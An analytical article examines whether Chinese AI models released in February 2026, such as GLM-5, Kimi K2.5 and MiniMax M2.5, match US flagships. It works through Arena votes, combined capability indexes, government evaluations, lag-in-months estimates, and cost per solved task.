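| GLM-5 | 1452 | 11 February | – |
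| Kimi K2.5 | 1452 | February | 50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1441 | 11 February | 52% |

The ratings come from slightly different dates, which could account for a gap of a few points. BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* lists Gemini 3 Pro, with over 25,000 votes, and Claude Opus 4.5. It must predate 6 February, when Claude Opus 4.6 joined the board, because Opus 4.6 would have ranked first. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* gives Opus 4.6 a margin of 6 points, and AI Info Trend's *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026?* reports 11,801 votes for it, which fits the formula above.

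The figures for Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 are the least reliable. They come from lzwjava's machine-written page *Top AI Text Models Arena Rankings*, which cites an Arena post about February's best open models. The same post lists GLM-5 at 1455, three points above its launch rating. That put GLM-5 first among open models by one point, which amounts to a tie.

In its report *GLM-5*, Z.ai calls the model "overall on par" with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on Arena. Arena's own launch-day post, quoted in TestingCatalog's *Z.AI launched GLM-5, new open-source model on chat and APIs* (2026), ranks GLM-5 11th overall and on par with two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 at high effort.

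The 37-point gap to Gemini 3 Pro is too large to be luck. Even if GLM-5 had only 2,000 votes at the time, the margin on the difference would be about √(15² + 4²), or 16 points. The gap to Claude Opus 4.5 is also 16 points, so that difference was borderline on launch day. The order was the same in later rankings. On 8 April, MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) ranked Gemini 3 Pro 5th and the two versions of Opus 4.5 11th and 13th, while GLM-5 was not in the top 18.

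Z.ai's description is still reasonable if "on par" means that most users would hardly notice a difference, since even Gemini should win only 55 of 100 comparisons. But by that standard, the older GLM-4.7 was nearly on par too. It trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by 27 points on the text board, which gives it an expected win rate of 46%. On GDPval-AA, which also ranks models through paired comparisons, it trailed by 193 points. Differences that are clear in longer work look smaller on the text board, so near-parity there is weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

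GPT-5.2 appears on Arena in several versions. OpenAI's chat version from 10 February was eighth in MUFG's ranking, above the newer GPT-5.4 at its standard setting (16th) and below GPT-5.4 at high effort (6th). A "GPT-5.2" rank on Arena is therefore weak evidence of how the model performs at the xhigh setting, which Z.ai and Moonshot used in their tables.

### Web coding

On the code board, users ask for a website or an app and try both results before voting, according to Sacra. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1567 points. *GLM-5 Scales Up* lists GLM-5 sixth with 1449, tied with Gemini 3 Pro and two points ahead of Kimi K2.5.

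These votes support the Gemini half of Z.ai's claim. The article gives no rating for Opus 4.5, so the Claude half remains unsettled. Opus 4.6 rated 118 points above GLM-5, which means that GLM-5 should win only 34% of their contests, compared with 43% on text.

CodeSOTA's *Best Open-Weight Models*, which ranks GLM-5 eighth in March, makes the same gap sound small by putting the model "just 7% behind Claude Opus 4.6". Percentage differences between ratings are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A rating 7% below Claude's 1567 is about 110 points lower, so Claude should win almost two out of three comparisons. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage gap would shrink to 4%, but the win rates would stay the same.

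GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same on both boards, although GLM-5 did much better in the outside tests of office work and in the simulated vending business. A voter sees one answer or one small app, which doesn't show whether a model can complete a long task. MiniMax M2.5 joined the text and code boards on 16 February. Its successor, M2.7, placed eighth on the code board the following month, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026).

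### Seed2.0's places on text and vision

ByteDance Seed reported that, as of 16 February, Seed2.0 ranked sixth on the text board and third on the vision board, where users ask about images. The model had joined both boards only a day earlier. It was a preview version that ByteDance was still experimenting with "before we finalize", according to the company's *Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview Model Release on Arena* (2026).

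The finished Seed2.0 Pro joined the text board on 6 April and was 18th two days later. New competition caused most of that fall. According to Arena's changelog, nine of the 17 models above it had arrived after 16 February, so Seed2.0 Pro would have been ninth without them. The eight older models above it included both versions of Claude Opus 4.5.

The third place on vision is weaker evidence than it seems of how the model compares with the US flagships. The changelog records no vision entry for GPT-5.2 before 25 February or for Claude Opus 4.6 before 31 March, and none at all for Opus 4.5. The log may have gaps, but of the usual three rivals, it lists only Gemini 3 Pro on the vision board by mid-February.

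More detailed figures exist for one category of the vision board, reading text in images. AITNT (2026) copied the ratings on 13 March and again on 26 March.

| Model, text in images | Rating | Margin | Votes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1311 | ±8.3 | 8,100 | 13 March |
| Seed2.0 preview | 1291 | ±13.3 | 2,100 | 13 March |
| GPT-5.2, chat version | 1274 | ±11.1 | 3,300 | 26 March |
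| Kimi K2.5 | 1271 | ±9.1 | 5,500 | 26 March |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 1269 | ±10.5 | 3,500 | 26 March |

Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 are tied with OpenAI's chat model. Seed2.0 trails Gemini by 20 points, slightly more than the 16-point margin of error for that gap, and should win 47% of blind comparisons between the two. That fits ByteDance's tables, in which the model did best on images.

### What voters reward

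Unlike scored tests, votes don't need an answer key, so they can cover requests such as a letter to a landlord or the design of a home page. Arena's users also bring their own questions every day, so a developer can't collect the whole test beforehand. But voters often can't check whether an answer is true. GLM-5 declined nearly half the questions on AA-Omniscience, and voters who don't know the facts may prefer a confident mistake to no answer.

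Private testing has drawn much of the criticism. Developers can try unreleased models on Arena under false names, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such tests, which it presents as early access for the public. A company that tests several versions and publishes only the highest-rated one benefits from luck. Suppose it tries ten equally good versions with 2,000 votes each. Each rating would have a standard error of about 8 points. The highest of the ten would on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 12 points, which is more than GLM-5's lead over GLM-4.7.

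Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. New votes remove the part of the score that came from luck, but the company can still pick the version voters like best. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 both had text ratings on release day, so people had probably voted on them beforehand.

In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in LMArena's blind comparisons. In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made that clearer. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to add the public version of the model and tightened its rules. ByteDance labelled its entry as a preview, and nothing suggests that it was tuned for votes.

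Arena's style correction adjusts for length and formatting but not charm. Arena has since built a similar correction for emotionally expressive answers. The code board has no style correction, which is partly defensible because a web page's appearance is part of the work. But a voter who tries a page for only a minute may miss a broken feature. Z.ai's own coding test suggests this matters for GLM-5, which often met most of a page's requirements without completing the whole task.

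An answer's position on the screen and the earlier conversation also affect votes. After each vote, Arena includes the winning answer in the conversation it gives to the next two models. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that Gemini 2.5 models did better when the earlier text came from their own family. Arena later found the same kind of advantage in contests that start from ordinary chats, and also found that voters there favored the answer on the left. It began correcting for both in those contests in May 2026, so the February ratings don't include the corrections.

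Many everyday requests are also too easy to distinguish strong models. Arena therefore runs a separate board, Arena Expert, which uses only the hardest 5.5% of prompts and, according to Arena, distinguishes models more sharply. Chinese models don't necessarily rank lower on harder prompts. In March, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max Preview ranked 15th on text overall, but 10th on expert prompts and 3rd in mathematics.

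By 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes, and models from Google, Meta and Anthropic held the top nine places (Arena, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, from February, was seventh with 1503 points, while Anthropic's far more capable Claude Fable 5.2 had 1502.

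## Combined indexes and estimates of the gap in months

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into one score. GLM-5 scored 50 on it in February 2026, one point below GPT-5.2, which suggests that Z.ai was about two months behind OpenAI. Epoch AI's combined index suggests a lag of nearly ten months for the same model.

### How the Intelligence Index works

According to Artificial Analysis, version 4.0 of the index ran from January to June 2026. Its tests fall into four categories, each worth 25% of the score.

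| Category | Tests in version 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA, τ²-Bench Telecom |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard, SciCode |
| General | AA-Omniscience, AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents), IFBench (following instructions) |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, CritPt |

Tests in the same category don't seem to count equally. GLM-5's score for agent work suggests that GDPval-AA counts twice as much as the telecom test, which would make it a sixth of the whole index.

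The next table shows scores on version 4.0. The scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are from January, and the rest are from February.

| Model | Intelligence Index v4.0 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 51 |
| GLM-5 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 |

*GLM-5 Scales Up* lists the scores of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and K2.5, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) adds the score of Alibaba's model. Artificial Analysis' February reviews of the other Chinese models don't include a score for Seed2.0.

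GLM-5 was the first open-weights model to reach 50 on this version, and it scored within two points of all three US models Z.ai had named. Kimi K2.5 was one point below Gemini 3 Pro and four below GPT-5.2. Qwen3.5 was three points below Gemini 3 Pro, the model Alibaba had compared it with, and M2.5 was nine points below GPT-5.2.

A one-point difference on the index is weak evidence that one model is better. One of the index's tests, Terminal-Bench Hard, has only 44 tasks. If GLM-5 and GPT-5.2 had opposite results on eight of them, the standard error of the difference on that test would be √8 / 44, or 6.4 points. If the test makes up half of the coding category, or 12.5% of the index, it alone contributes a standard error of 0.8 points to the gap between the two models.

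GLM-5 was close to the best US model for only eight days, until Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini scored 57, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the version 4.0 table from 31 May.

### What the average hides

MiniMax M2.5 scored only two points higher on the index than its predecessor, M2.1, but its results changed much more in two areas. In Artificial Analysis' review of MiniMax M2.5, the score for agent work, such as producing a spreadsheet, rose from 47 to 56. That category counts for a quarter of the index, so the nine-point gain adds 2.25 points, which is about the whole improvement. But the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rose from 67% to 88%, meaning that when the new model didn't produce a correct answer, it more often gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

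The next version, M2.7, gained another eight points a month later. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) gives it a score of 50, the same as GLM-5, and attributes the gain to better agent work and fewer hallucinations. However, M2.7 did slightly worse than M2.5 on SWE-rebench's February bug-fixing tasks.

GLM-5's average also benefited from its habit of declining questions. The weights that Artificial Analysis published for the next version of the index, 4.1, make it possible to see how much this can matter. There, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 8% and avoiding hallucinations for 4%, so the test contributes

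points = 0.08 × accuracy + 0.04 × (100 − hallucination rate)

With its March figures, GLM-5 would get 4.8 points (0.08 × 26.9 + 0.04 × 66), compared with 4.3 for GPT-5.2 and 4.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. GLM-5 would tie with Gemini even though Gemini answered twice as many questions correctly. This scoring is a defensible way to reward caution, but it makes the index a poor guide for someone who needs a model that knows a lot.

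The index also leaves out GLM-5's worst result, which was solving 5% of the hidden grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. If that test counted for 10% of the index and the existing ten tests for the other 90%, GLM-5 would fall from 50 to 45.5 (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 5). GPT-5.2 would stay at about 51, so its lead would grow from one point to almost six.

### The same models on a new set of tests

Artificial Analysis replaces tests when the best models have nearly mastered them. According to VentureBeat, top models scored about 50 on version 4.0 of its index, compared with 73 on the previous version. The company changed the tests again in June 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It dropped IFBench, which no longer separated the leading models, and switched to harder versions of the terminal and customer service tests. It also let agents take 250 turns per office task instead of 100, and raised the weight of agent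 work to 34%.

| Model | Version 4.0, 31 May | Version 4.1, 16 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |

Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's successor to K2.5, went from seven points behind Claude Opus 4.8 to 13 behind under the new tests, though neither model had changed. Google's model lost as much as Moonshot's, so the new tests didn't simply favour US models.

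GLM-5.1's score also fell sharply. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 51, the highest score of any open model. It was not among the top four open models on version 4.1 of the index, where the fourth scored 42, so it must have lost at least nine points.

Old tests make models look closer than they are. GLM-5 and other strong models scored close to 100% on the telecom test in version 4.0, so it added almost the same number of points to each of their totals. This probably contributed to the near-tie between GLM-5 and GPT-5.2 in February, but no one can say how much without running GPT-5.2 on the newer tests.

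The share of private tests has also grown. In version 4.1, only AA-Omniscience and CritPt had private questions or answers, and together they made up 18% of the index. By September, private tests made up 45% of version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis. The later versions are therefore better protected against contamination than the one in use in February.

Artificial Analysis lists Qwen3.5 at 34, and its later release page for GLM-5 shows an estimated 28. Qwen3.5 has not necessarily overtaken GLM-5, because the two scores may come from different versions of the index, which shouldn't be compared.

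### Turning a score into months

A lag in months is easier to grasp than a gap in points. The usual calculation is

lag = date a Chinese model reached a score − date a US model first reached it

GLM-5 reached a score of 50 on 11 February 2026. The first US model to score at least 50 on version 4.0 was GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. The lag is 62 days, or two months.

A small change in GLM-5's score would have changed the lag considerably. With 49 points, it would have matched Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, for a lag of 2.6 months. With 52, the first US model to reach that score would have been Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, for a lag of six days. The index can't reliably separate models a point apart, so "two to three months" is about as precise as this estimate can be.

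Kimi K2.5 lagged by at least 70 days, counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. The gap didn't close that spring. Kimi K2.6 reached 54 on 20 April, at least two months after the first US model passed that score.

Recode China AI wrote in February that Chinese labs were staying within three months of the top US models, but it gave no calculation. Its estimate agrees with the Intelligence Index but shouldn't count as separate evidence, because the same article uses that index to rank the Chinese models.

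This calculation compares release dates. If the leading company keeps a finished model private for three months and the other releases its model at once, the lag in ability is longer than the lag between releases.

### Longer lags on Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single estimate of a model's ability. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model doesn't need a result on every benchmark to get a score.

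Scores and release dates from Epoch AI allow the same calculation as before:

| Model | ECI | Margin of error | First US model with that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 | GPT-5 at the latest, 7 August 2025 | at least 5.7 months |
| GLM-5 | 146.6 | 143.9–153.0 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 9.9 months |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 146.1 | 143.0–153.0 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 10 months |

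The three US models in the parity claims all score higher on this index than the Chinese models. GPT-5.2 scores 153.7, Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 149.9. Kimi K2.5 is fairly close to Opus 4.5, and GLM-5 is seven points below GPT-5.2.

The margins of error leave the size of the gap very uncertain. GLM-5 would be less than three months behind if its true score were at the top of its range, within half a point of Gemini 3 Pro, and more than ten months behind if it were at the bottom. The US models' scores are also uncertain.

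A second method divides the score gap by the rate of progress and depends less on individual release dates. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. When GLM-5 came out, the best US model on the index was GPT-5.3-Codex with 155.9, 9.3 points more than GLM-5. At 14 points a year, a gap of that size takes about eight months to cover (9.3 / 14 × 12). The same method gives Kimi K2.5 a lag of about five months.

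Epoch and Artificial Analysis also disagree about which Chinese model was better. GLM-5 leads K2.5 by three points on the Intelligence Index but trails it by 1.6 on the ECI, a gap well within the margins of error. Agent work, GLM-5's strongest area, makes up a quarter of the Intelligence Index. On a set of competition mathematics problems that Epoch runs, GLM-5 scored 80%, compared with 87% for Alibaba's model, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*.

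Edwards and Emberson (2026), in Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in an October 2025 analysis. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

The four-month figure looks short given Epoch's own scores. Edwards and Emberson put the average gap at 8 points, which would take almost seven months to cover at 14 points a year. They also describe it as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover. The four-month figure may come from a different way of matching models, or from open models released later in the spring. For the February models, five to ten months fits Epoch's data better.

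### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs its own tests of Chinese models. Its reports cover models released just before and after the February wave, but none from the wave itself.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The best US model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December, CAISI (2025) reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, the predecessor of K2.5. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 63.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4. It scored 40.0% on the security test Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5, but beat every other model in CAISI's table on one mathematics competition. CAISI didn't convert either set of results into months.

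CAISI (2026) first estimated the gap in months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose expected release had made the other labs hurry in February. It tested the model in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, level with GPT-5.

The method comes from school testing. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

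p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then draws one trend line through the best US models and another through the best Chinese models, and compares the two over time. The lag therefore doesn't depend on a point or two in one model's score, whereas it did for GLM-5 on the Intelligence Index.

CAISI puts the models' abilities on a scale where every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

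| CAISI test (score in %) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Three mathematics competitions, average | 96 | 94 | 98 |

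DeepSeek's model matches Opus 4.6 in science and slightly beats it in mathematics. It falls behind on cybersecurity, on hidden puzzles and on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. The pattern was similar in February, when the Chinese models did well on familiar mathematics and badly on ARC-AGI-2. But the puzzle gap had shrunk quickly. ARC Prize had measured only 4% for DeepSeek V3.2 two months earlier, although it counts solved tasks slightly differently from CAISI.

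CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap depends as much on the choice of subjects as the Intelligence Index does. CAISI gives equal weight to five areas, so cybersecurity counts for a fifth, and so does abstract reasoning, which consists of ARC-AGI-2 alone. If each area's score is the plain average of its tests, Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7.7 points across all five areas, but by only 2.4 without cybersecurity and ARC-AGI-2. A company that wants help with science or mathematics would find DeepSeek's model much closer to the frontier than eight months suggests.

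The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability clearly differs between mathematics and cybersecurity, and the fitted number is a compromise between the two. CAISI estimated the model's cybersecurity score from only part of the test. Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench while it stays private.

CAISI isn't a neutral party either. The Trump administration directed it to evaluate Chinese models in its AI plan, and CAISI's September 2025 announcement quoted the commerce secretary saying "American AI dominates". That is a reason to look closely at CAISI's choices, but it took precautions in the DeepSeek test. It fixed its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly.

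DeepSeek's estimate for its own model isn't far from CAISI's. CFR, a US foreign policy think tank, quotes the company's technical paper as putting V4 three to six months behind the frontier. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports another government estimate, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Across 70 narrow cybersecurity tests, AISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It found that GLM-5.2, a later Z.ai model, performed most like Claude Opus 4.6. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

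CAISI's report describes a US lead that tends to be about eight months, which is a steady gap. Some press coverage, including The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, nevertheless took the report as evidence that China was losing ground.

### Later in 2026

The gap seemed to narrow sharply in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) suggests that a US lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed.

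A week later the British and American institutes published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target. The best US models did so in about 20. The institutes called these results preliminary, and they cover only cybersecurity, but K3 had clearly not caught up in every field.

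In August, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) listed GLM-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 53 that month. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 with less than a twentieth of GLM-5.2's parameters.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5 of the index, two points above Opus 5's 63. But Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B* gives Opus 5 only 51 on version 4.3.2, which was in use that autumn, so the scores from August and November can't show whether the Chinese models were catching up. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index, described in its *AI Trends*, which estimates ability with the same kind of statistical model that CAISI uses.

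## Price per token and cost per completed task

The new Chinese models were all much cheaper per token than the US flagships, but not always cheaper to use. On SWE-rebench's February bug-fixing tasks, MiniMax M2.5 cost about a quarter as much per solved task as GPT-5.2 at medium effort, while GLM-5 cost 26% more than GPT-5.2.

### List prices in February 2026

APIs charge different prices for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model generates. Output includes the model's reasoning, even if the customer never sees it. Many hosts also charge less for cached input, which is text they processed in an earlier request and kept.

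| Model ($ per million tokens) | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 0.47 | – | 2.37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.60 | – | 3.60 |
| GLM-5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.75 | – | 14.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.00–4.00 | – | 12.00–18.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 5.00 | – | 25.00 |

The prices for K2.5 and GLM-5 come from Moonshot's price page for Kimi and Z.ai's *Pricing* page, and Alibaba's come from Artificial Analysis. The input price for MiniMax's M2.5 differs between sources. MiniMax says in its launch post that M2.5 costs half as much as a faster version priced at $0.30 for input and $2.40 for output, which implies an input price of $0.15, but Artificial Analysis lists $0.30.

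ByteDance claims in its *Seed2.0 Model Card* that its token prices are "roughly an order of magnitude lower" than those of frontier models. That is accurate for Claude Opus, which costs 10.6 times as much for input and 10.5 times for output. GPT-5.2 costs only 3.7 times as much for input and 5.9 times for output.

GLM-5 has the highest input price of the Chinese models, more than half GPT-5.2's. The Hugging Face article *GLM-5* called it "quite pricey" compared with earlier GLM models, and Z.ai raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% in the week of the release.

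### Why the bill differs from the price list

Models write very different amounts of text to answer the same question. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine sets of questions and compared the total costs. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more. When they left out the cost of reasoning tokens, the number of these reversals fell by 70%.

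In Chen and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.5 cost $290, GPT-5.2 $527 and Claude Opus 4.6 $768. GPT-5.2's list price, which they calculate by adding the input and output prices, is 4.4 times Kimi's. Its bill was only 1.8 times as high because Kimi generated 91.6 million reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 generated 34.1 million. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Kimi cost more than GPT-5.2, at $44 to $35. An earlier comparison, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones.

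Chen and colleagues report a cost of $23 for MiniMax M2.5, which is suspiciously low. At $1.20 per million output tokens, $23 covers at most 19 million, about a fifth of what Kimi generated. In Artificial Analysis' tests, M2.5 generated more than 60% as many tokens as Kimi. The researchers may have run M2.5 with less reasoning than usual or not counted all of its tokens.

Agents have a second large cost, which is rereading. At every step, the harness sends the model the whole conversation again. If each step adds k tokens, then after n steps

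total input = k × n(n + 1) / 2

If a model takes fifty steps of 1,000 tokens each, the conversation is 50,000 tokens long, but the customer pays for 1.275 million input tokens because each step resends all the earlier text. The discount for cached text can therefore matter more than the list price. Claude Sonnet 4's average cost per task on SWE-rebench fell from $5.29 in August 2025 to $0.91 in September, after caching was turned on. In February 2026, 94% of Kimi K2.5's tokens came from the cache, and it cost $0.21 per task. On a host with no cache discount, the same tokens would have cost at least $0.92.

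MiniMax's best-known price claim looks too low because it leaves little for input tokens. The company says its faster version of M2.5 can run for an hour at 100 tokens per second for $1. The output, 360,000 tokens at $2.40 per million, costs $0.86, which leaves $0.14 for input. But MiniMax reports that M2.5 used 3.52 million tokens per SWE-bench Verified task and took 22.8 minutes, which is 9.3 million tokens an hour. Even if 90% of them came from the cache at MiniMax's discounted price, the input would cost about $0.50, which is still very cheap but more than the $0.14 the claim allows.

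### Cost per solved bug

The last column is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved, so it includes the cost of failed attempts. For GLM-5, that is $0.76 / 0.628, or $1.21.

| Model, SWE-rebench, February 2026 | Tokens per task (millions) | From cache (%) | Cost per task | Solved (%) | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3.5 Flash | 3.75 | 82 | $0.14 | 59.6 | $0.23 |
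| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.33 | 90 | $0.13 | 54.6 | $0.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.54 | 94 | $0.21 | 58.5 | $0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 1.01 | 78 | $0.62 | 64.4 | $0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.42 | 82 | $0.66 | 62.3 | $1.06 |
| GLM-5 | 2.22 | 79 | $0.76 | 62.8 | $1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.30 | 93 | $1.12 | 65.3 | $1.72 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 2.96 | 91 | $1.18 | 59.9 | $1.97 |

GLM-5 cost 29% less per task than Claude Opus 4.6, a much smaller gap than the list prices suggest. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Z.ai cited, has no February result, but it cost $1.15 per task on SWE-rebench's October 2025 set, about the same as Opus 4.6 in February.

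GLM-5 was cheaper per token than GPT-5.2 but cost more in total because it used 2.2 times as many tokens. Averaged over all tokens, GLM-5 cost $0.34 per million and GPT-5.2 cost $0.61, or 1.8 times as much.

Better caching probably wouldn't have changed the order. GLM-5.1 got 92% of its tokens from the cache on the same tasks. With the same share, GLM-5 would have cost about $0.24 less per task at Z.ai's prices, and GPT-5.2 would have cost about $0.22 less, assuming the 90% discount OpenAI gave on GPT-5-Codex.

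SWE-rebench has no February cost figure for GPT-5.2 at xhigh, the setting Z.ai used in its comparison, and GLM-5 might well be cheaper than GPT-5.2 at that setting. But GPT-5.2 did hardly better at xhigh than at medium in January, so a customer who wants bugs fixed has little reason to pay for xhigh.

The price claim is much stronger for Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, the other two Chinese models with claims of parity in coding. GPT-5.2 cost 2.7 times as much per solved task as Kimi K2.5 and four times as much as M2.5. Opus 4.6 cost nearly five times as much as Kimi K2.5 and seven times as much as M2.5. MiniMax had said that M2.5 cost 10% as much per task as Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-rebench, an outside test, it cost 12% as much, which roughly confirms MiniMax's figure. StepFun's model cost as little per solved task as M2.5 and solved more tasks.

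These costs leave out the time a person spends checking the result. If checking costs h dollars per attempt, the formula becomes

cost per solved task = (model's cost + h) / solve rate

With a checking cost of h = $5, or five minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour, GPT-5.2 costs $8.73 per solved task, Kimi K2.5 $8.91, GLM-5 $9.17, Opus 4.6 $9.37 and M2.5 $9.40. M2.5 is the cheapest of the five before checking is included, but it costs more than GPT-5.2 once checking costs more than $2.60. A company that can test results automatically therefore saves money with the cheaper models, but the savings matter little to one whose developers read every change.

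The harness can also matter more than the model. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 cost $4.91 per task, over four times as much as Opus 4.6 in SWE-rebench's own harness, and solved fewer tasks.

On harder tests, a low solve rate can offset a low price. GLM-5's attempts at the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were cheap, but few succeeded, so ARC Prize's figures work out to $5.40 per solved puzzle. That is close to the $5.85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and more than the $3.59 for GPT-5.2 at xhigh. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest cost, at $2.33 per solved puzzle.

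### The cost of running the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis publishes what it costs to run each model through its whole index. The results are much better for GLM-5 than SWE-rebench's.

| Model | Cost of the run | Output tokens (millions) | Output tokens × list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,486 | 58 | $1,450 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | $2,304 | 130 | $1,820 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $1,510 | 29 | $725 |
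| Gemini 3 Pro | $988 | – | – |
| GLM-5 | $547 | 110 | $352 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $371 | 89 | $267 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $125 | 56 | $67 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are from Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026), and those for GLM-5 are from its *GLM-5* review. The costs of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from January and are from The Decoder's report on the launch of version 4.0 of the index.

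GPT-5.2 cost 4.2 times as much as GLM-5, Claude Opus 4.5 cost 2.8 times as much, and Gemini 3 Pro cost 1.8 times as much. GLM-5 scored within two points of all three on the index, so on this evidence Z.ai did offer similar performance at a much lower price.

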